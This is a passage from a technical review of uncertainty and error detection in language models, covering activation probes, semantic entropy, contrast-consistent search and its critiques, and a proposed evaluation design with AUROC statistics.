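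What a probe learns also depends on its training labels. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs every question with one right and one wrong answer, so the classifier cannot succeed just by recognizing hard questions. The training set must also include questions the model gets wrong. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe cannot learn to detect uncertainty from questions that the model has memorized or that are too easy for it. This will become a bigger problem as models answer more of the standard questions correctly.

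### Predicting correctness

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared probes with two scores that need no training, using three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the answer's tokens | 0.578 | 0.785 | 0.692 |
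| P(True) | 0.555 | 0.680 | 0.693 |
| Probe on the final token | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.776 |

The probe was no better than the token probabilities on TriviaQA but much better on TruthfulQA. Framing gaps are least useful on TruthfulQA because its questions tend to elicit misconceptions.

The probe may have achieved this result by learning which kinds of question tend to mislead the model, rather than by detecting false beliefs. Zhou and colleagues did not test their probes on subjects outside the training data. They also found that the best layer to probe was usually in the middle of the network, but that nobody has a principled way to choose it.

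### Predicting semantic entropy

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes without using correct answers. For each training question, they recorded the activations for the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a linear classifier to predict the group from the activations. For a new question, the probe estimates from one answer whether ten answers would disagree.

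The probe predicted semantic entropy fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the model and the questions. It worked almost as well with activations from the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. One test gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions also fell, although its training data had included no such passages.

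Kossen and colleagues' probe scored well on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. They suspect that it did so by recognising the format of yes/no questions, which are common in the set and leave little room for different answers.

The semantic entropy probe predicted errors about as well as a correctness probe when both were tested on the kind of questions they were trained on. The differences in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe. On datasets left out of training, the semantic entropy probe was better for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. A likely reason is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. For example, a correctness probe can learn that the model is usually wrong about chemistry, which doesn't help it predict errors on history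 questions.

Semantic entropy calculated from ten samples predicted errors better than the probe did. Like semantic entropy, the probe misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Neither kind of probe distinguishes epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A model may be unsure of the next word because it lacks a fact, as in "Vänern is the largest lake in...", or because many continuations are reasonable, as in "Vänern is...". Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model to tell these cases apart. They labelled a small model's uncertainty about the next token epistemic if the larger model was confident, and aleatoric if the larger model was also unsure.

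They then trained probes, using only Wikipedia articles, to predict the label from the small model's activations. All the tokens in the results below had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits under the small model, roughly equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. The small model's entropy therefore barely distinguished the two classes, with an AUROC of 0.54 for LLaMA.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
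|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

These figures come from an easier version of the task, which excluded tokens for which the large model's entropy was between the two classes. When the researchers put those tokens back, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to 75%. The labels are also imperfect, because a fact that neither model knows is labeled as chance.

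Ahdritz and colleagues tried a second method that needs neither a larger model nor training. They put a possible continuation into the prompt as a hint, repeated the original text, and measured whether the model copied the hint. They expected more copying when the model lacked a fact than when the outcome was open. The method separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA 7B, but performed at or only slightly above chance for Pythia. The LLaMA result resembles Wang and Stengel-Eskin's finding that models accept suggested answers more readily when they are wrong. It supports using framing gaps to measure uncertainty, because it suggests that a model's answers can be easier to sway when the model lacks knowledge than when the outcome is open.

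### Transfer to new subjects and wordings

Later work has generally confirmed that correctness probes transfer poorly between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several tasks and tested it on the others, where it usually failed. When the researchers limited the probes to a few activations, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones.

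Probes generalize better when they are trained on more varied data. With Llama-3.3-70B, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 for probes tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Probes for five types of truth also worked on one another's data, but a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had an AUROC of 0.28 on those five types, meaning that it usually ranked false statements above true ones. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each.

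A probe may also depend on wording, as a model's answers do. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 on new TruthfulQA questions with paraphrased answers, but the paraphrases only added openings such as "To be precise". *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded the questions themselves, and the AUROC fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. The models in that study had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary correctness probes. Replacing a few words also lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the question into another language and back, which would be surprising if wording were the only cause.

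### Contrast-consistent search

One kind of probe uses the complement gap as its training signal. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in the activations that changes when a statement is negated. The method needs no correct answers for training.

The researchers turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average activation across all the "Yes" texts from the activation for each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". Without this step, a probe could satisfy the training objective just by detecting which word comes last.

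A linear probe turns the activations for the two texts into probabilities $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ that each is true. Training minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\big(p_i^+, p_i^-\big)^2\right).$$

The first term is the square of the complement gap, because $p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-) = p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1$. Minimizing this term alone would be useless, because a probe can do so without any information from the activations. A probe whose weights are all zero gives 0.5 to every text, which makes every gap zero.

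The second term rules this out by requiring one of the two probabilities to be close to zero. Answers of 0.5 and 0.5 now give a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of only 0.0025. The second term would also fail by itself, since a probe could give 0 to both texts, but the first term would then be 1.

The method averages $p_i^+$ and $1 - p_i^-$ and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5. The training does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so for their reported accuracies Burns and colleagues used whichever direction was more accurate on the test questions. This one choice used the correct answers, though they also describe a way to make it without them.

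The unsupervised probe had an average accuracy of 71.2% over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers reached 67.2% after a correction for their bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the unsupervised probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations can contain information that the model's answers do not show.

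The method uses the gap to choose a probe, not to identify questions the model is uncertain about. The second term pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 even on questions the model can't answer, so they measure its uncertainty poorly.

### Other features that fit the same rule

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that a probe can satisfy this objective by detecting many things other than knowledge. Any yes/no property of a question will work, such as whether it has more than ten words. If the question has the property, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text, and if it doesn't, the probe gives the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the objective are zero. In the word-count example, the probe gets a perfect score by answering "yes" to questions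 with more than ten words and "no" to the rest.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. If we replace each probability p for a question with 1 − p, the answer flips but the size of the gap stays the same. With a slightly corrected version of the second term, the total loss also stays the same, whichever answers we flip.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. The researchers tested whether it does by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the language model Chinchilla, the probe's accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%. In many runs, it identified the added word perfectly instead. The runs differed only in their random starting values.

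In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, which would not be the review's sentiment either.

The consistency rule may also contribute little when the method works. Principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most, gave similar answers and was 97–98% as effective by one calculation from the original results. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the activations for "Yes" and "No", not from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1.

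Burns suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so people could examine each one and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different groups believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalization to address the problem that the most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reformulated the method so that it has an exact solution. This removes the dependence on random starting points, but accuracy stayed about the same, and the exact solution can still be the wrong feature.

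Newer methods that learn without correct answers have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used logical consistency to label data, but did no better than guessing when the researchers' hidden preference was for poems that mention the sun. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), every method tested lost accuracy when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. This weakness is another reason not to read a small complement gap as a sign of knowledge.

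### Probes and negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested contrast-consistent search and a probe trained on statements labelled true or false, using a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They found that both methods failed to generalize "in very basic ways". The supervised probe had learned from statements without negation and failed on the same statements with "not" added.

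In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler aimed to build a probe that also works on negated statements. They separated two directions in the activations, one of which tracks truth in all statements. The other points one way for true plain statements and the opposite way for true negated ones, so a probe trained only on plain statements may fail to distinguish the two directions. Their classifier told simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

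In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the result depends on the layer. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, using plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning they scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every comparison. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both. The layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied was between these two ranges, where the two directions were about equally strong.

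A probe would produce a misleading complement gap if it read a layer where the network had not yet processed the word "not". For example, an early-layer probe might give 0.95 to "Paris is in France" and also 0.95 to "Paris is not in France", because both sentences link Paris with France. The two probabilities sum to 1.9 instead of 1, so the gap is 0.9, even though the model has no doubt about where Paris is.

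Results may depend on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this on Llama models of different sizes, but counted a transfer to negated statements as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5, which is chance level. Even a probe that handles negation can fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts became much less reliable when judging a statement required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

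### Belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses probes to study how a model's beliefs fit together. For example, a model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The paper takes each other statement that the model does not reject and checks whether the model's support for the belief stays above a threshold when that statement is given. The belief's stability is the share of statements for which it does.

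One probe was trained to classify statements as true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented places and drugs. A second probe did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". The tests covered 12 models and used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings.

The researchers checked whether the probabilities for each pair of statements satisfied four rules required for coherence. One rule is that "Given x, P" cannot be more likely to be true than P, because under the logic they use it can be true only if P is. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four rules. Most violations were small, and making the probabilities coherent typically required an adjustment of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings.

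Cities are probably the most familiar of these subjects, so the order fits the idea that incoherence grows with ignorance. However, this is a comparison of only three subjects. The probabilities also come from two separately trained probes, so some of the incoherence must be due to the probes rather than the model. One simpler kind of probe gave larger violations for the same models.

Stability was somewhat related to behaviour. Dies and colleagues compared beliefs that a model supported about equally strongly, then challenged the model three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36. They did not test whether unstable beliefs were more often false, and they note that a false belief which resists all counterevidence would be highly stable. A user looking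 for errors would miss such a belief by checking stability, as they would by checking the complement gap.

### Practical differences from framing gaps

The main practical difference is that probes need the model's activations, which users of commercial models can rarely see. The table also compares the other requirements.

| Signal | Needs activations? | Needs correct answers for training? | Model runs per new question | New subjects |
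|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement gap | No | No | 2 | Nothing to retrain, but typical gaps may differ |
| Paraphrase spread | No | No | About 5, plus rewording | Nothing to retrain, but some questions are hard to reword |
| Correctness probe | Yes | Yes | 1 | Often fails |
| Semantic entropy probe | Yes | No, but about 10 samples per training question | 1 | Better than correctness probes |
| Contrast-consistent search | Yes | No, except perhaps to fix the direction | 2 | May find a different feature |

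The difference in computing time can be large. When Xin and colleagues timed their method with six paraphrases, it took 23 to 83 times as long as scoring the original question once. Writing the paraphrases took 67–97% of that time. The ratio is high partly because scoring a multiple-choice question takes a single pass through the network, so it would be lower for questions that need long answers.

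Framing gaps can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but converting a gap into a confidence requires some checked answers, so this advantage over probes is smaller than it appears in the table. With a few hundred checked answers, a user with access to the model's weights could instead train a correctness probe for the same subject.

A search found no study that scores both framing gaps and probes against correct answers on the same questions. Xin and colleagues came closest by comparing paraphrasing with a trained probe, but they did not use disagreement as a score or measure how well either method detects errors. AUROCs from separate papers are not directly comparable, because AUROC depends on which model made the errors and how hard the questions were. It is therefore unknown whether a framing gap would find errors that a good probe misses.

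## How to run a fair test on held-out questions

A single experiment could compare complement gaps, paraphrase spread, repeated sampling and a probe on the same answers from one model. True/false statements such as "The composer died before 1750" suit it best, because they have clear negations and a computer can mark the answers exactly. Half of the statements should be true, so that the model can't score well just by favouring "true". The model needs open weights, since the probe reads its activations.

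### The answer to judge

Before calculating any scores, researchers should run the model once on each statement at a temperature of 0 and keep that verdict as the answer every method evaluates. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) and *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) both fix the answer this way.

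The choice matters because the majority answer can differ from the original one. Suppose the statement is false and the model first answers "true", but 12 repeats give "true" five times and "false" seven times. The disagreement is then a useful warning about the original answer, which is wrong, but a false alarm about the majority answer, which is right. Agreement also has to be measured against the answer being graded, so for the original answer it is 5/12, not 7/12.

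The test should compare majority answers separately and include their accuracy, because a method that corrects errors is useful even if it is no better at flagging them.

### Splitting the statements

All framings of a statement should be on the same side of the train/test split. If "The composer died before 1750" is a training statement and its negation is a test statement, a probe can learn the label of the first and reverse it for the second. Related facts can also reveal a label. For example, if the composer attended a concert in 1760, the first statement must be false, so all statements about one composer should be on the same side too.

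A workable split would have 1,500 statements for training and 1,000 for the test. Researchers would train the probe on 1,000 of the training statements and use the other 500 to choose its layer, the sampling temperature and the instructions. They must also use only the training statements to estimate the average bias in the gap and set any thresholds. Otherwise the test partly measures how well they tuned each method to the test questions.

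Thresholds can fail even when they are set and tested on separate questions. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 questions to set thresholds for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge and another 1,000 to test them. The thresholds ranged from 0.01, which accepted nearly every answer, to 0.98, which rejected nearly every answer.

A second test set should cover a subject absent from the training data, because probes often transfer poorly. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia instead of science questions, its AUROC on one set of science questions fell from 0.79 to 0.73.

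### Twelve calls for each method

Each black-box method gets 12 calls per statement, in addition to the one call that produced the fixed answer.

| Method | Calls | Disagreement score | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 12 of the original | Share of verdicts that differ from the fixed answer | None |
| Paraphrase spread | 2 for each of 6 wordings | Variation between wordings | Writing and checking 5 rewordings |
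| Complement gap | 6 of the original, 6 of its negation | Absolute gap after bias correction | Writing and checking 1 negation |
| Probe | None | Predicted chance of error | Access to activations and 1,000 marked answers |

The six wordings include the original. Repeated sampling also uses the original, because a randomly chosen rewording could be a weaker baseline, as in Cox and colleagues' equal-budget comparison.

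Every call should ask the model for both a verdict and a probability. With six answers to each framing, the gap between framings can have a standard error of 0.29 if it is calculated from verdicts alone. If it is calculated from stated probabilities that vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is only about 0.06.

To separate disagreement from confidence, researchers should also score the average probability that the fixed answer is right, separately for each of the three sets of calls. Asking about a statement and its negation cancels response bias, so the negation method could do well because its average probability is better, even if the gap between the two probabilities is useless.

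Testing semantic entropy requires a second experiment with short-answer questions, because true/false verdicts leave nothing to group by meaning. If the question is when a composer died and the fixed answer is "1752", the tester can apply the negation method by asking the model whether the composer died in 1752 and, separately, whether the composer did not die in 1752. Because the negation method has the model judge a fixed answer, while semantic entropy has it generate new ones, repeated judgments of the same claim would be a useful extra baseline.

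### Measures of success

Researchers can compute the AUROC directly from the raw scores. To measure calibration, they must convert each score into a probability of error by fitting a curve to the training statements, using the same type of curve for every method. They can then calculate the calibration error and Brier score on the test statements. Müller and colleagues warn against relying on calibration error alone.

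Accuracy when the model answers only a fixed share of the questions, such as 90%, 80% or 50%, is easier to relate to practical use. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the model withholds the 200 with the highest uncertainty. If 120 of those are wrong, accuracy on the other 800 rises from 70% to 77.5%. Withholding 200 answers at random would leave it at about 70%, and a perfect ranking would raise it to 87.5%.

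Fixing the share of questions answered lets researchers compare the rankings without relying on thresholds. A real system needs a threshold, so researchers should also report results for the threshold chosen in training. A threshold meant to withhold 20% of answers may withhold 5% or 50% on a new subject.

### Added value over the other signals

A gap with a good AUROC may still be redundant if it flags the same errors as repeated sampling or the probe. A combined model can test this. Let $q$ be the probability that the fixed answer is wrong, $c$ the stated confidence in it, $u$ the disagreement among repeats, $h$ the probe's score and $g$ the complement gap:

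$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 u + \beta_3 h + \beta_4 |g|.$$

Researchers fit this model with and without the last term, then compare the two versions on the test statements. They can test paraphrase spread the same way. They fit the combined model on the 500 training statements not used to train the probe. The probe will be more accurate on the other 1,000 than on new statements, so a model fitted on those would give the probe too much weight.

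The version with the gap uses 24 calls, so its improvement might come from the extra calls. Replacing the gap with 12 more repeats of the original statement shows how much the extra calls add by themselves. A stricter comparison keeps the total at 12 calls, using either 12 repeats or six calls for each framing. The six calls for the original statement still measure disagreement among repeats, but with more noise.

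*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) is a precedent for combining signals. Adding information about whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty score tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. The paper does not yet extend the approach to fully automatic ambiguity labels, whereas measuring the gap between equivalent framings needs no labels.

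The combined model should also include simple features of the question, such as its subject and length. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score based only on each question's difficulty, not on the answer, and it had an AUROC of 0.83. If gaps only reveal that a composer is obscure, a count of how often the name appears online might predict errors equally well without any calls to the model.

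### How many questions

The precision of an AUROC depends on the numbers of right and wrong answers. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, use a formula by Hanley and McNeil to plan medical studies. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_w$ wrong and $n_r$ right answers, the full formula gives a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_w n_r}},$$

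where

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ estimates the chance that two random wrong answers both have higher uncertainty than one random right answer. $Q_2$ estimates the chance that one random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than two random right ones. With 300 wrong answers, 700 right answers and an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 299 \times 0.0267 + 699 \times 0.0711}{300 \times 700}} \approx 0.017.$$

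The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.77 to 0.83. With 500 questions and only 25 errors, roughly the situation for GPT-5-mini on CoQA in Wang and Zhang's evaluation, the standard error would be 0.054. Because strong models make few errors, testing them with the same precision requires harder questions or many more of them.

The formula assumes a particular shape for the scores, but it seems to work well on real data. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the individual scores, across 40 datasets. The two gave very similar standard errors and differed most on datasets with only eight and sixteen positive cases.

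#### Comparing two methods

Two methods tested on the same questions tend to do well or badly together, because some samples of questions contain more errors that are easy to detect. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.017 and the two estimates have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of their difference is

$$0.017\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

The standard error of the difference is 0.024 if the two estimates are independent and 0.011 if their correlation is 0.8. A difference of 0.03, similar to the gains from rewording that Cox and colleagues found on TriviaQA, would be about 1.2 standard errors in the first case and 2.8 in the second. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this correlation and can hide a real difference.

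Paired resampling takes the correlation into account without a formula:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 test questions, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate both methods' AUROCs on this sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

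If several statements concern the same composer, researchers should draw composers instead of statements and keep each composer's statements together. Treating related statements as independent would make the interval too narrow.

Emir and colleagues also calculate how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. Distinguishing AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84 takes 225 cases in each group if the two tests' scores have a correlation of 0.8, but 517 if the correlation is 0.5. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, 300 wrong and 700 right answers are about as informative as 355 of each, so 1,000 statements with a 30% error rate would be enough at a correlation of 0.8 but not at 0.5. Distinguishing 0.80 from 0.82 takes 909 cases in each group even at a correlation of 0.8, or about 2,600 statements at the same error rate.

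### Changing the prompt

A ranking of confidence methods under one set of instructions may not hold under another. Xia and colleagues tested five methods on nine models, using ten versions of the instruction to answer and seven versions of the instruction to state a confidence, while leaving the questions unchanged. GPT-4o correctly named the frog in the children's series *Hector's House* as Kiki, but its stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the instruction. P(True) for the same answer ranged from 0.38 to 1.00.

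The table shows averages over the nine models. The last column gives the standard deviation of the confidence in an answer across versions of the instruction.

| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Variation across instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.774 | 0.276 | 0.061 |
| Token probability, rescaled using marked answers | 0.766 | 0.239 | 0.016 |
| Separate classifier trained on marked answers | 0.754 | 0.211 | 0.013 |
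| Token probability | 0.729 | 0.287 | 0.084 |
| Stated confidence | 0.629 | 0.382 | 0.096 |

P(True) has the best AUROC but is only third on the other two measures. However, scores that stay within a narrow range have an advantage in the variation column. For the frog question, rescaling narrowed the range of token probabilities from 0.80–1.00 to 0.64–0.68. Xia and colleagues also measured whether confidence changes when the answer's meaning changes, and the rescaled probabilities did worse than random numbers on that test.

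Zhao and colleagues show that how methods rank can depend on the prompt. They tested six methods for deciding when Mistral-7B should decline to answer multiple-choice questions. One of them, a probe, ranked second by F1 score with the original prompts (0.64) and first when the prompts had small changes such as typos or shuffled options (0.68). It fell to third when the prompt began with one worked example (0.45).

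A method's average score can also stay the same while its decisions on individual questions change. In one method, the researchers asked the model to reconsider its answer, and the F1 score stayed at 0.50 after the small changes. But when they shuffled the answer options, only 46% of the questions flagged under either order were flagged under both.

Neither study tested complement gaps or semantic entropy, so we don't know how stable their rankings are. The proposed experiment should run every method under several instructions and report the results for each. A researcher who picked one instruction after seeing the test results could probably make a favoured method win.

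### Errors in the grading

True/false statements avoid most grading problems, but the short-answer experiment needs a grader, usually another language model. Random grading errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ the share marked right that really are right. An expression derived by Santilli and colleagues then simplifies to

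$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

Suppose a grader mismarks a random 5% of the 300 wrong answers and 5% of the 700 right ones. Then 89% of the answers marked wrong are actually wrong ($a = 0.89$), and 98% of those marked right are actually right ($b = 0.98$). A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.76. These errors affect all methods alike, so their expected order doesn't change.

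Grading errors that are related to the uncertainty score are worse because they can change how the uncertainty methods rank. Some graders count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and they tend to mark long answers wrong. Long answers also look uncertain, because the probability of an answer's full text falls with every added word. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone competed with uncertainty methods under such graders, but came last when language models did the grading. The proposed experiment should therefore include answer length as a baseline.

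*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a favourable choice of grader could help each method. Perplexity, a score calculated from token probabilities, was among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases with the paper's reference grading and in 44% with the grader that favoured it most.

Language-model graders also vary. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single grader, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance could reach 0.04, more than twice the sampling error in the 1,000-question example. Averaging results from four different graders roughly halved that deviation. The graders should not be the same models that group the answers or check the rewordings, because shared mistakes could inflate a method's score. People should also check a sample of the grades. Santilli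 and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, and language-model graders matched those marks better than the other grading methods did.

### Questions with a known source of uncertainty

Ordinary test questions show whether a signal predicts errors but not why. Questions about known chances can help explain why. For example, researchers could ask the model whether a ball drawn at random from a bag of seven red and seven blue balls will be red. They could then compare the signal on questions like this with the signal on obscure factual statements to which the model also gives a probability of about 0.5.

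If the gaps are as large for the statements about the ball as for the obscure statements, they probably reflect how close the probability is to 0.5 instead of missing knowledge. Larger gaps for the obscure statements would be evidence that the gap reflects missing knowledge. Repeated verdicts about the ball may split evenly even if the model gives a probability of 0.5 every time, so sampling can suggest uncertainty when the model has all the relevant information. The AUROC should exclude the questions about the ball, because no amount of knowledge would make those verdicts reliably right.

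The short-answer experiment can use questions with several valid answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) introduces 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one too vague to answer. For example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two valid answers. A model that knows both may alternate between them and look uncertain.

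The paper tested 16 methods on five models and scored them with a ratio that is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them perfectly. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one answer and 0.43 on those with several, while stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. Vague questions caused the opposite problem, since the models often chose one interpretation and looked too certain. On a mixture of vague and single-answer questions, semantic entropy scored 0.44 and stated confidence scored 0.42.

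Varied answers don't reliably identify the vague questions, because the model may also vary its answers when it lacks knowledge. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) instead estimates ambiguity from possible interpretations of the question. Another possible baseline is Yadkori and colleagues' method, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). The method gives a score of zero if a model's answers are independent draws from one fixed belief, so it should react less to inherently ambiguous questions.

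Questions about common misconceptions test the opposite case, in which the model is wrong but looks certain. Tan and colleagues compared errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples with errors that varied. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the repeated ones. A probe trained on the same kind of question scored 0.92 and 0.79, so it still found many errors that sampling missed. Repeated errors may matter more in stronger models, because varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, while repeated ones did not.

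Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost automatically because of how the researchers selected them. To test repeated sampling fairly, the proposed experiment should use a separate batch of samples to identify the unanimous answers. It can then measure whether gaps and paraphrase spread are larger for the wrong unanimous answers than for the right ones. If about 120 of the 300 errors and 640 of the 700 right answers are unanimous, similar to the proportions that Arana and colleagues found, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of 0.03. The experiment could therefore detect even a fairly weak signal on the errors that repeated sampling misses.
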